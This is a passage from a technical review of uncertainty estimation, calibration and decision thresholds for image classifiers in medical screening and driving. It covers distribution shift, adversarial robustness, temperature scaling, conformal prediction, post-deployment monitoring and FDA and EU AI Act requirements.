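For dropout, accuracy rose slightly, from 86.8% to 88.2%, while the AUC fell sharply. This can happen when the remaining errors are mostly in one class. Suppose the remaining images show 90 healthy eyes and 10 diseased ones, and the network is equally certain about all its answers. If it recognizes every healthy eye but misses half of the diseased ones, its accuracy is 95% and its AUC is 75%. The AUC is the more informative measure here for a screening program.

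Variational inference was the weakest method in the table on American images, but it did far better than dropout or the ordinary ensemble on Indian images under referral. The weight noise may have lowered its confidence on Indian images that the plain network was certain about. This result may not generalize, because the same method did badly in Band and colleagues' other test.

For that test, the networks were trained only on eyes with no, mild or moderate disease and evaluated on 3,524 severe cases, so every error was a missed case of serious disease. Accuracy rose steadily as the system referred more images, as intended. Dropout reached 100% accuracy on the remaining images after referring about half, while the plain network had to refer nearly 20% more. The other variational methods did worse than the plain network. Standard variational inference assigned low uncertainty to many of its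 wrong answers, so the system would not have referred those patients to a specialist.

*Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) states that variational networks become more uncertain where training data are sparse, but it also cites large evaluations in which they often became overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. It attributes this overconfidence to the approximation, which makes the posterior too narrow, rather than to Bayesian averaging itself. The two retinal tests are consistent with this account, since the same method can be suitably cautious under one shift and confidently wrong under another.

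### New scanners and pretrained backbones

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, provide the broadest recent evidence on natural shifts. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. Four were medical, where the shifts were changes of mammography scanner, chest X-ray source, retinal camera and tissue-slide stain. They compared networks trained from scratch with networks fine-tuned from large pretrained backbones, including CLIP and DINOv2, which was trained on unlabeled photographs.

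The fine-tuned networks were better calibrated on both familiar and shifted images, whichever correction Roschewitz and colleagues applied. Based on a separate test, they attributed this to the pretraining rather than the size of the backbones. Ensembles of three networks improved calibration further, and ensembles of fine-tuned networks gave the best overall results. Fitting a temperature for each member before averaging gave better calibration under shift than fitting one temperature to the finished ensemble, but somewhat worse calibration on familiar images for most tasks.

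The most effective correction for a single network was to add photographs of textures, such as fabric and stone, to the images used for fitting the temperature. Roschewitz and colleagues added about one texture photograph for every ten ordinary images. This improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks for networks trained from scratch, although the textures were unrelated to mammograms or tissue slides. With the texture photographs included, temperature scaling did at least as well as a method designed for shifted images.

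The likely explanation is that the unrelated images raise the fitted temperature, which makes the model less confident about everything. That would also explain why the correction often worsened calibration on familiar images and often harmed ensembles, whose averaging already lowers confidence. A clinic that uses it accepts underconfident predictions on familiar scans to guard against overconfident ones after a change of scanner.

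These tests measured ECE and the Brier score, not referral performance. With two classes, changing a single temperature doesn't change the order of the images by confidence, so the texture photographs couldn't help a clinic choose which chest X-rays to refer. The study also left out Bayesian networks, but it cites 2023 work by Seligmann and colleagues, who found ensembles more effective under shift than any single Bayesian method.

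The choice of backbone also affects calibration in medical models of the same size. In *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models*, Huang and Razavian (2026) compared several versions of ViT-Large on nine collections of retinal images, tissue slides and chest X-rays. They froze each backbone and trained only a last layer. Backbones pretrained on images from the same medical specialty generally had lower ECE than those pretrained on everyday photographs.

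One exception was UNI, a tissue-slide model that did comparatively badly on one collection of tumor slides. Huang and Razavian suspect a mismatch between its pretraining images and that collection. A backbone trained to recognize 21,000 everyday categories was generally among the worst calibrated, even though its weights didn't change during the medical training. Temperature scaling reduced many of the calibration errors, but models that started out worse generally stayed worse. A hospital should therefore compare backbones before it tries to correct one.

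### Weight noise and activation noise on the same network

None of these benchmarks compares weight sampling with activation sampling from the same posterior in a large vision model. The two methods would agree in fully connected layers, but in a vision transformer, activation sampling with separate noise for each token could be overconfident where weight sampling is not. Testing both on shifted images would show how large this effect is.

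Ovadia and colleagues tested two methods that sample only at the last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50. One put a diagonal Gaussian posterior over that layer's weights, and the other applied dropout to the activations entering it. Dropout did better on corrupted images, with a median ECE of 0.071 against 0.106 and a Brier score of 0.723 against 0.766. On CIFAR-10, the two methods had nearly equal ECEs.

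This doesn't show that activation noise is better than weight noise, because dropout in a fully connected layer also amounts to sampling weights, only from a different distribution. The result does support the earlier argument about last-layer posteriors. On damaged CIFAR-10 images, neither method was better calibrated than the plain network, while dropout throughout the network cut the median ECE from 0.127 to 0.034.

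Dao and colleagues tested sampled features against Monte Carlo dropout and a last-layer Laplace approximation on a transformer, and report better calibration than existing methods. But the transformer was small, and their method also changes the network itself, so the location of the noise isn't the only difference between the methods. For larger models, the closest comparison is by Wieczorek and colleagues, who tested weight sampling against single-pass variance propagation on ViT-Base and BEiT-3, using familiar kinds of images.

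### Unfamiliar objects on the road

A driving system must detect unfamiliar objects within a busy scene, so driving benchmarks usually require a class and an uncertainty score for every pixel instead of one answer for the whole image. Blum and colleagues introduced such a benchmark, Fishyscapes, in 2019. They used it to compare softmax confidence, Bayesian methods and methods that measure how unusual a network's features are, and concluded that detecting unfamiliar objects was far from solved even in ordinary street scenes.

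The task is hard because an obstacle can cover a tiny share of the pixels in a frame. A frame of 1,920 × 1,080 has about 2.07 million pixels, and a box far ahead on the road might cover 500 of them. A detector that flags all 500 and just 1% of the others still produces about 20,700 false alarms, so only 2.4% of the flagged pixels belong to the box. Many false alarms come from the edges of familiar objects, where a pixel could belong to either the car or the road behind it. Total entropy is rightly high at these edges, but that uncertainty is no reason for the car to brake.

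In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, a 2021 benchmark by Chan and colleagues with real photographs of unexpected objects, Monte Carlo dropout did about as well as plain softmax confidence. Methods trained on examples of out-of-place objects did much better. Sampling a network's weights seems to add little here if the network was not trained to recognize unfamiliar objects. Both benchmarks predate current large backbones, whose broader pretraining may have changed the size of the gap.

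### Deliberate changes to an image

Unlike fog or a new scanner, an attacker can search for the change to an image that does the most damage. The attacker computes how the classifier's output responds to each pixel and shifts every pixel slightly in the harmful direction. Each change is too small to see, but a color image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers that can be changed. If the logit for "malignant" is a weighted sum of these numbers with an average absolute weight of 0.01, changing each by 1/255 of its range can move the logit by 150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 5.9. In a two-class model, that is enough to raise a probability of 5% to 95%.

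Real networks aren't linear, but they behave much like linear models over small distances. Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) changed a photograph of a panda imperceptibly, and a network's prediction went from panda with 58% confidence to gibbon with 99% confidence. Transformers, like older convolutional networks, are brittle under small changes, and *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of transformer failures, lists this among the weaknesses that remain poorly understood.

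An attacker can also change a network's confidence without changing the class it predicts. Galil and El-Yaniv demonstrated this in 2021 on networks trained on ImageNet. Their attack raised the confidence of wrong answers and lowered that of right ones, so the networks ended up more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. The attack worked against softmax confidence, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, and one version needed no knowledge of the network under attack.

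Checking accuracy wouldn't reveal such an attack, because accuracy stays the same. In a skin-cancer screening service that refers low-confidence cases to a dermatologist, raising the confidence of a missed melanoma from 0.6 to 0.95 would prevent its referral. Lowering the confidence of correct answers would send the dermatologist so many easy cases that the service would no longer save any time.

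Sampling makes an attack harder if the attacker ignores it, because an image change tailored to one sampled network may not fool the next. An attacker who knows about the sampling can average the pixel gradients over many draws and attack the averaged prediction. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods for detecting manipulated images against attackers who knew which method was in use. Disagreement between dropout passes was the hardest to defeat, but they still defeated it by changing the images more.

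In *Attacking Bayes* (2024), Feng and colleagues tested whether Bayesian networks are naturally robust. Fairly simple attacks changed the averaged predictions and evaded detectors based on predictive uncertainty. Networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which approximates the posterior more accurately, were also vulnerable, so crude approximation can't fully explain the weakness. Feng and colleagues also found that several earlier claims of robustness resulted from experimental errors. In fully connected networks, activation sampling offers no more protection than weight sampling, because its averaged prediction responds to each pixel in exactly the same way.

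## From uncertainty signal to decision rule

Suppose a screening service classifies a photograph of a skin lesion. The classifier returns logits of 4, 1 and 0 for its three classes, which the softmax turns into a confidence of 0.94 for the top class. A recalibration step, fitted on earlier patients, lowers this to 0.74. The service answers automatically only at 0.80 or above, so the image goes to a dermatologist. If the service samples several networks, it must also average their predictions, which interacts with the recalibration.

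In *ShiftGuard* (2026), Gogulapati used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 to test five scores that a service could compare with its threshold. The top probability and the entropy separated right answers from wrong ones equally well, with an AUROC of 0.923. Adding a measure of how far an image's features lay from those of its predicted class lowered this to 0.881. The test covered one training run and only familiar images, so distance may still help to catch unfamiliar ones, such as a photograph of a coffee cup. For ordinary errors, the simple scores are a sensible first choice.

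### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax:

p_j = exp(z_j/T) / Σ_k exp(z_k/T)

With T = 2, the lesion's logits become 2, 0.5 and 0, and its probabilities become 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. Dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in the same order, so a single network's predicted class never changes.

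The developer chooses the temperature T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on labeled images kept out of training. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that there is exactly one such T if the network misclassifies at least one of these images. At that T, the average negative log-likelihood equals the average entropy of the predictions, which is the value we would expect if the predicted probabilities were correct.

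If the network gets every held-out image right, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the fit pushes every confidence toward 1. A network with 95% accuracy has about an 8% chance of making no errors on 50 images, so this could happen at a small clinic. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, which is a reasonable precaution but also prevents the correction that an underconfident network such as ConvNeXt needs.

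With two classes, temperature scaling doesn't change how the images rank by confidence, so a threshold of 0.80 after scaling with T = 2 accepts the same images as a threshold of about 0.94 before scaling.

With more classes, the order can change a little. Suppose image A's top logit leads a single serious rival by 0.5, while image B's leads two rivals by 1.3 each. Their confidences are 0.62 and 0.65 at T = 1, but 0.56 and 0.49 at T = 2. This reordering depends only on the spread of each image's logits and adds no new information about which image is hard. Rabanser and Papernot found that it barely improved selective prediction. They also warn against histogram binning, which replaces all the scores in a range with one value, so the service can't tell the images in that range apart.

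Input-dependent uncertainty can separate two images that have the same logits. Denoodt and Oramas (2025), in *Efficient Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration via Variance-Based Smoothing*, give each input its own temperature:

T(x) = max(1, a(s + b))

Here s is the standard deviation of the logits across patches of the input, averaged over the classes, and a and b are settings tuned on held-out data. With a = 1 and b = −1, an image with s = 1.5 keeps its original confidence of 0.94. An image with the same logits but s = 4 gets a temperature of 3 and a confidence of 0.61. The same formula works if s measures disagreement between ensemble members instead of patches.

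On noisy inputs, the plain network and the network with a fixed temperature both became overconfident, while confidence under the variable temperature usually followed the drop in accuracy better. The variable temperature is set by the disagreement between patches, and it failed on CIFAR-10 images distorted by affine transformations (such as rotation or shearing), where that disagreement shrank as the distortion grew.

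### Calibrate before averaging, or after?

*Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (Rahaman and Thiery, 2020) showed that calibrating each network in an ensemble and then averaging their predictions can leave the ensemble badly calibrated. The table gives the paper's results for residual networks on CIFAR-100.

| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
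| Average of the networks | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.78 |
| One network with its own temperature | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Average of networks with their own temperatures | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.86 |
| Average of the networks, then one temperature | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.77 |

The individually calibrated networks were about 71% accurate, with average confidence close to that. Averaging raised accuracy to 78%, but it can't raise confidence, because the top probability of an average is never higher than the average of the top probabilities. The ensemble was therefore underconfident by several points, and more disagreement among its members made this worse. The plain networks were overconfident, so averaging partly corrected them.

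The same thing happens with sampled weights. In another of Rahaman and Thiery's tests on CIFAR-100, the networks were trained on blends of pairs of images, which tends to make them underconfident. Averaging predictions raised ECE from 4.9% for single passes to 9.1% with Monte Carlo dropout, and from 3.3% to 5.5% with SWAG.

One remedy is to average the probabilities and fit a single temperature to the result. Another is to apply one shared temperature to every network's logits, chosen to work best after averaging. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) found in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* that the two perform about equally well and that both are preferable to separate temperatures. The gains were often modest, and for one small network classifying molecular graphs, the shared temperature could make calibration worse.

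The choice between these two remedies can still change a diagnosis. Suppose three sampled networks give probabilities of malignancy of 0.999, 0.20 and 0.20. Their average is 0.47, so the prediction is "benign", and it stays "benign" when a temperature of 2 applied after averaging moves the probability to 0.48. Applying the same temperature before averaging changes the three values to 0.97, 0.33 and 0.33, which average 0.55, so the prediction becomes "malignant". Anyone who scales before averaging therefore has to measure accuracy again.

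Roschewitz and colleagues found that, under distribution shift, fitting a separate temperature to each ensemble member worked better than fitting one to the finished ensemble. That fits the explanation above, since an ensemble that starts out underconfident can lose some accuracy before it becomes overconfident. A clinic that expects new scanners might accept the initial underconfidence, but it should do so knowingly.

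### A threshold with a guarantee

The service's operators want the error rate on its automatic answers to stay below 0.5%. Suppose they fix a threshold, then collect new labeled images and find no errors among the n that pass. If the true error rate were 0.5%, the probability of finding no errors would be 0.995ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 598, so 598 accepted images without an error support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 0.5%. If the service answers 60% of images automatically, the operators need about 1,000 labeled images to get 598 accepted ones.

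A clean result is hard to obtain even for a good classifier. One with a true risk of 0.1%, five times better than required, still has a 45% chance of making at least one error in 598 images. With one error, the service needs 947 accepted images, and with three about 1,550. The general rule comes from the binomial distribution. For k errors among m accepted images, the upper limit on the risk is the value r that solves

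Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(m, j) rʲ (1 − r)^{m−j} = 0.05

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j images out of m. For the 3 errors in 600 from the earlier example, r is about 1.3%.

This exact bound needs 598 clean images. Hoeffding's inequality, a popular general-purpose bound, also gives a valid guarantee, but it would need 59,915 by the formula in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026).

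The guarantee also depends on what counts as an error. If 4 patients in 1,000 have melanoma, a program that calls every lesion benign has a risk of 0.4% and meets the limit. A screening service therefore needs a separate requirement for the share of melanomas the program catches, tested on enough patients with melanoma.

### Trying many thresholds

A developer often tries many thresholds on the same images and keeps the one that lets the classifier answer the most cases with an observed risk under the limit. This favors thresholds whose observed risk was low by chance. In Zhou and Wang's simulations with 200 labeled examples and a 5% limit, the true error rate exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials.

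The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of a false claim equally among all the thresholds tried. With 20 thresholds, each has to pass at the 0.25% level, which requires 1,196 clean images instead of 598. With 100 thresholds, each requires 1,517. The number of images grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of thresholds.

Gogulapati applied the correction to 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. With 1,000 labeled images and an error limit of 5%, the best rule using entropy answered 84.8% of the test images and got 2.05% of those wrong. The gap between 2.05% and 5% is the margin needed to prove the claim with so few images. With 250 images, two of the five scores had no threshold that could be shown to meet the 5% limit. A limit of 0.5% couldn't have been proved for any score, because 315 combinations require 1,746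 images classified without error and only 1,000 were available.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) used a binary search, which tries only about 13 thresholds for 5,000 images, and divided the error allowance among those steps. On CIFAR-10, the paper claimed a risk below 1% at 99.9% confidence while answering 78.6% of the test images, and the observed risk was 0.92%. However, the labels used in earlier steps help determine which threshold is tried next, so it is safer to correct for every threshold the search might have reached.

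*Learn then Test* (2021) treats each threshold as a separate hypothesis test. The developer can therefore fix an order in advance, from strict to lenient, test each threshold at the full 5% level, and stop at the first failure. The 5% does not have to be divided among the thresholds, because a false claim can occur only if the first unsafe threshold in the sequence passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. The sequence has to start at a threshold that accepts enough images to be able to pass. If labels are plentiful, it is even easier to choose the threshold on one set of images and test it once on another.

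None of these corrections helps when the new images come from a different source than the images used to set the threshold. Zhou and Wang set thresholds on some groups of simulated data and tested them on others. The exact bound was supposed to fail in at most 10% of trials, but it failed in up to 30%. Using the strictest threshold required by any known group mostly solved the problem, but at a 10% risk limit it cut the share of inputs the classifier answered from 62% to 2%.

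### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a different kind of answer, a set of classes that should contain the true one with a chosen probability. The usual version, split conformal prediction, works with any trained classifier. For a 90% promise and 99 labeled images kept out of training, the steps are:

1. For each of the 99 images, compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true class.
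2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff. In general, this is the score at position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up.
3. For a new image, include every class whose own score, 1 minus its probability, is no higher than the cutoff.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.7, so a class needs a probability of at least 0.3 to be included in the set. The lesion with probabilities of 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10 gets a set of one class, and a lesion with 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15 gets a set of two.

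The guarantee requires no assumption about the network. If the new image comes from the same source as the 99 others, the score of its true class is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the scores. The probability that it is among the lowest 90, and that the set therefore contains the true class, is at least 90%. The guarantee holds even for a poor network, but the sets are large.

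In conformal prediction, "coverage" means the share of prediction sets that contain the true class, not the share of images a selective classifier answers. The 90% is an average over possible calibration samples as well as over new images. For a single sample of 99 calibration images, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points, and for a sample of 1,000 by about 1 point.

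A bigger problem is that coverage is averaged over all images, so it can meet the target overall but miss it for some classes. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested conformal prediction on seven kinds of skin lesion. The prediction sets met the overall coverage target, but they contained the true class too often for ordinary moles and too rarely for every other class, including melanoma. In *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (2026), one medical classifier with an 80% target reached 80.3% coverage overall but 58.8% for a rare class. Setting a separate cutoff for each class fixes this if the clinic has enough labeled examples of the rare classes.

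A change in the mix of patients is enough to break the coverage guarantee. Suppose the prediction sets contain the true class for 95% of moles and 60% of melanomas. At a general practice where 14% of lesions are melanomas, overall coverage is 90%. At a specialist clinic where half are melanomas, it falls to 77.5%, although the classifier, the camera and the appearance of each disease are the same. Mehrtens and colleagues saw the guarantee fail in this way on tissue slides, and also when the slides came from new hospitals. Recalibrating on 1,000 image patches from the new hospitals' slides restored it. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) tries to reduce the loss of coverage using unlabeled images from the new source, which are easier to get than labeled ones.

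Mehrtens and colleagues advise against answering automatically whenever the conformal set contains a single class. In their two-class example, a classifier meets a 90% coverage guarantee by returning both classes for 90% of patients and a single wrong class for the other 10%, so every automatic answer is wrong. Real classifiers are far better than that, but the guarantee doesn't exclude it. For deciding which patients to refer, a threshold with a bound on the risk among accepted images is the right tool. Conformal sets are more useful when there are many classes and a doctor can work with a short list.

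### Time budgets and smaller models

A guarantee applies to the whole procedure that produced the scores, including the number of draws. Suppose an image has a true averaged probability of 0.76 and the threshold is 0.80. With a standard error of 0.07, as with 8 draws in the earlier example, the image passes by chance about 28% of the time. A service that sets its threshold using 200 draws but uses 8 in deployment will let more of these images through than it did in testing. The service has to fit the temperature and test the threshold with the same number of draws it uses in deployment.

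An adaptive rule, like the one from Denoodt and Hess, concentrates its draws on borderline images. The rule must also specify what happens to images that are still undecided when time runs out, and the cautious default is to refer them to a person. A clinic can queue such an image for review, but a car can't wait for a person's answer within a 33-millisecond frame. Abstaining in a car therefore has to mean something else, such as slowing down or relying on another sensor until later frames resolve the uncertainty.

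Compressing the networks saves memory and often time. Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 32 reduces the memory for 30 copies of ViT-Base from about 10 GB to 2.6 GB. But if a layer's weights lie between −0.5 and 0.5, 8 bits allow steps of about 0.004, and rounding typically moves a weight by about 0.001. The posterior standard deviation in the earlier IVON example was 0.00125, so rounding would disturb the weights almost as much as sampling does. This might change how much the networks disagree while hardly affecting accuracy, so a compressed model needs its own temperature and its own threshold test.

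### Monitoring and the referral queue

After deployment, the service receives true diagnoses mainly for the images it refers, because a dermatologist looks at them. It gets little feedback on its automatic answers, which are the ones the guarantee covers.

A change in the referral rate can warn of a problem without any diagnoses to check against. If the service handles 1,000 images a day and normally refers 40%, chance moves that share by about 1.5 percentage points from day to day. A jump to 45% would be a good reason to check whether the camera or the patient group has changed. A steady rate is weaker evidence that the network is working well, because a network can be confidently wrong on new images, as the plain network was on the retinal scans from India.

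The service can check this directly by sending a random sample of its automatic answers to a dermatologist. If it checks 100 a week and the risk has risen to 2%, it has an 87% chance of finding at least one error in the first week. But it would have a 39% chance even at a risk of 0.5%, so a single error is weak evidence that the risk has risen. Collecting 598 checks takes six weeks. If staff test the running total every week, they need a method that corrects for repeated testing, just as they would if they tried many thresholds.

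Referrals also take staff time. At three minutes per image, 400 referrals a day take 20 hours of a dermatologist's work. If a new camera raises the referral rate to 55%, they take 27.5 hours. A service with no spare capacity would develop a backlog just when its classifier has become less reliable. Lowering the threshold to clear the queue would mean the guarantee no longer holds. The service should decide beforehand who reads the extra images and when to switch off automatic answers altogether.

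### What US and EU law requires

Under US and EU law, manufacturers of these systems must measure performance, control risks and monitor the product, but they can choose which uncertainty method to use.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. One of its more specific rules, 21 CFR 886.1100, covers retinal screening software. It requires clinical tests of sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values (the shares of positive and negative results that are correct), with a confidence interval for each. If several images come from one patient, the analysis may not treat them as independent without justification. The tests must also show how much results vary with the operator and the camera. More generally, 21 CFR Part 820 requires a quality-management system and, since February 2, 2026, has incorporated the international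 standard ISO 13485.

Fitting a new temperature or moving the threshold in a device that the FDA has already reviewed may require a new submission. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets a manufacturer describe such updates, and how it will test them, in a "predetermined change control plan". If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without new submissions. A draft guidance from January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends reporting performance for subgroups of patients and planning for monitoring after release, but FDA guidance isn't binding.

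The European Union's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) already requires diagnostic devices to be accurate enough for their purpose. Manufacturers must state the limits of that accuracy and monitor their devices on the market.

The EU's AI Act (2024/1689) adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, and a risk limit with such a threshold would suit this requirement well. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and the instructions for use must state the accuracy. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output, override it and guard against relying on it too much. Article 72 requires monitoring after release. The Act sets no maximum ECE and doesn't mention Bayesian networks or conformal prediction.

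Most of these duties don't apply yet, because the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, where the 2024 Act placed medical devices, they will apply from August 2, 2028. The Act's high-risk duties don't apply directly to road vehicles, which follow separate type-approval rules.
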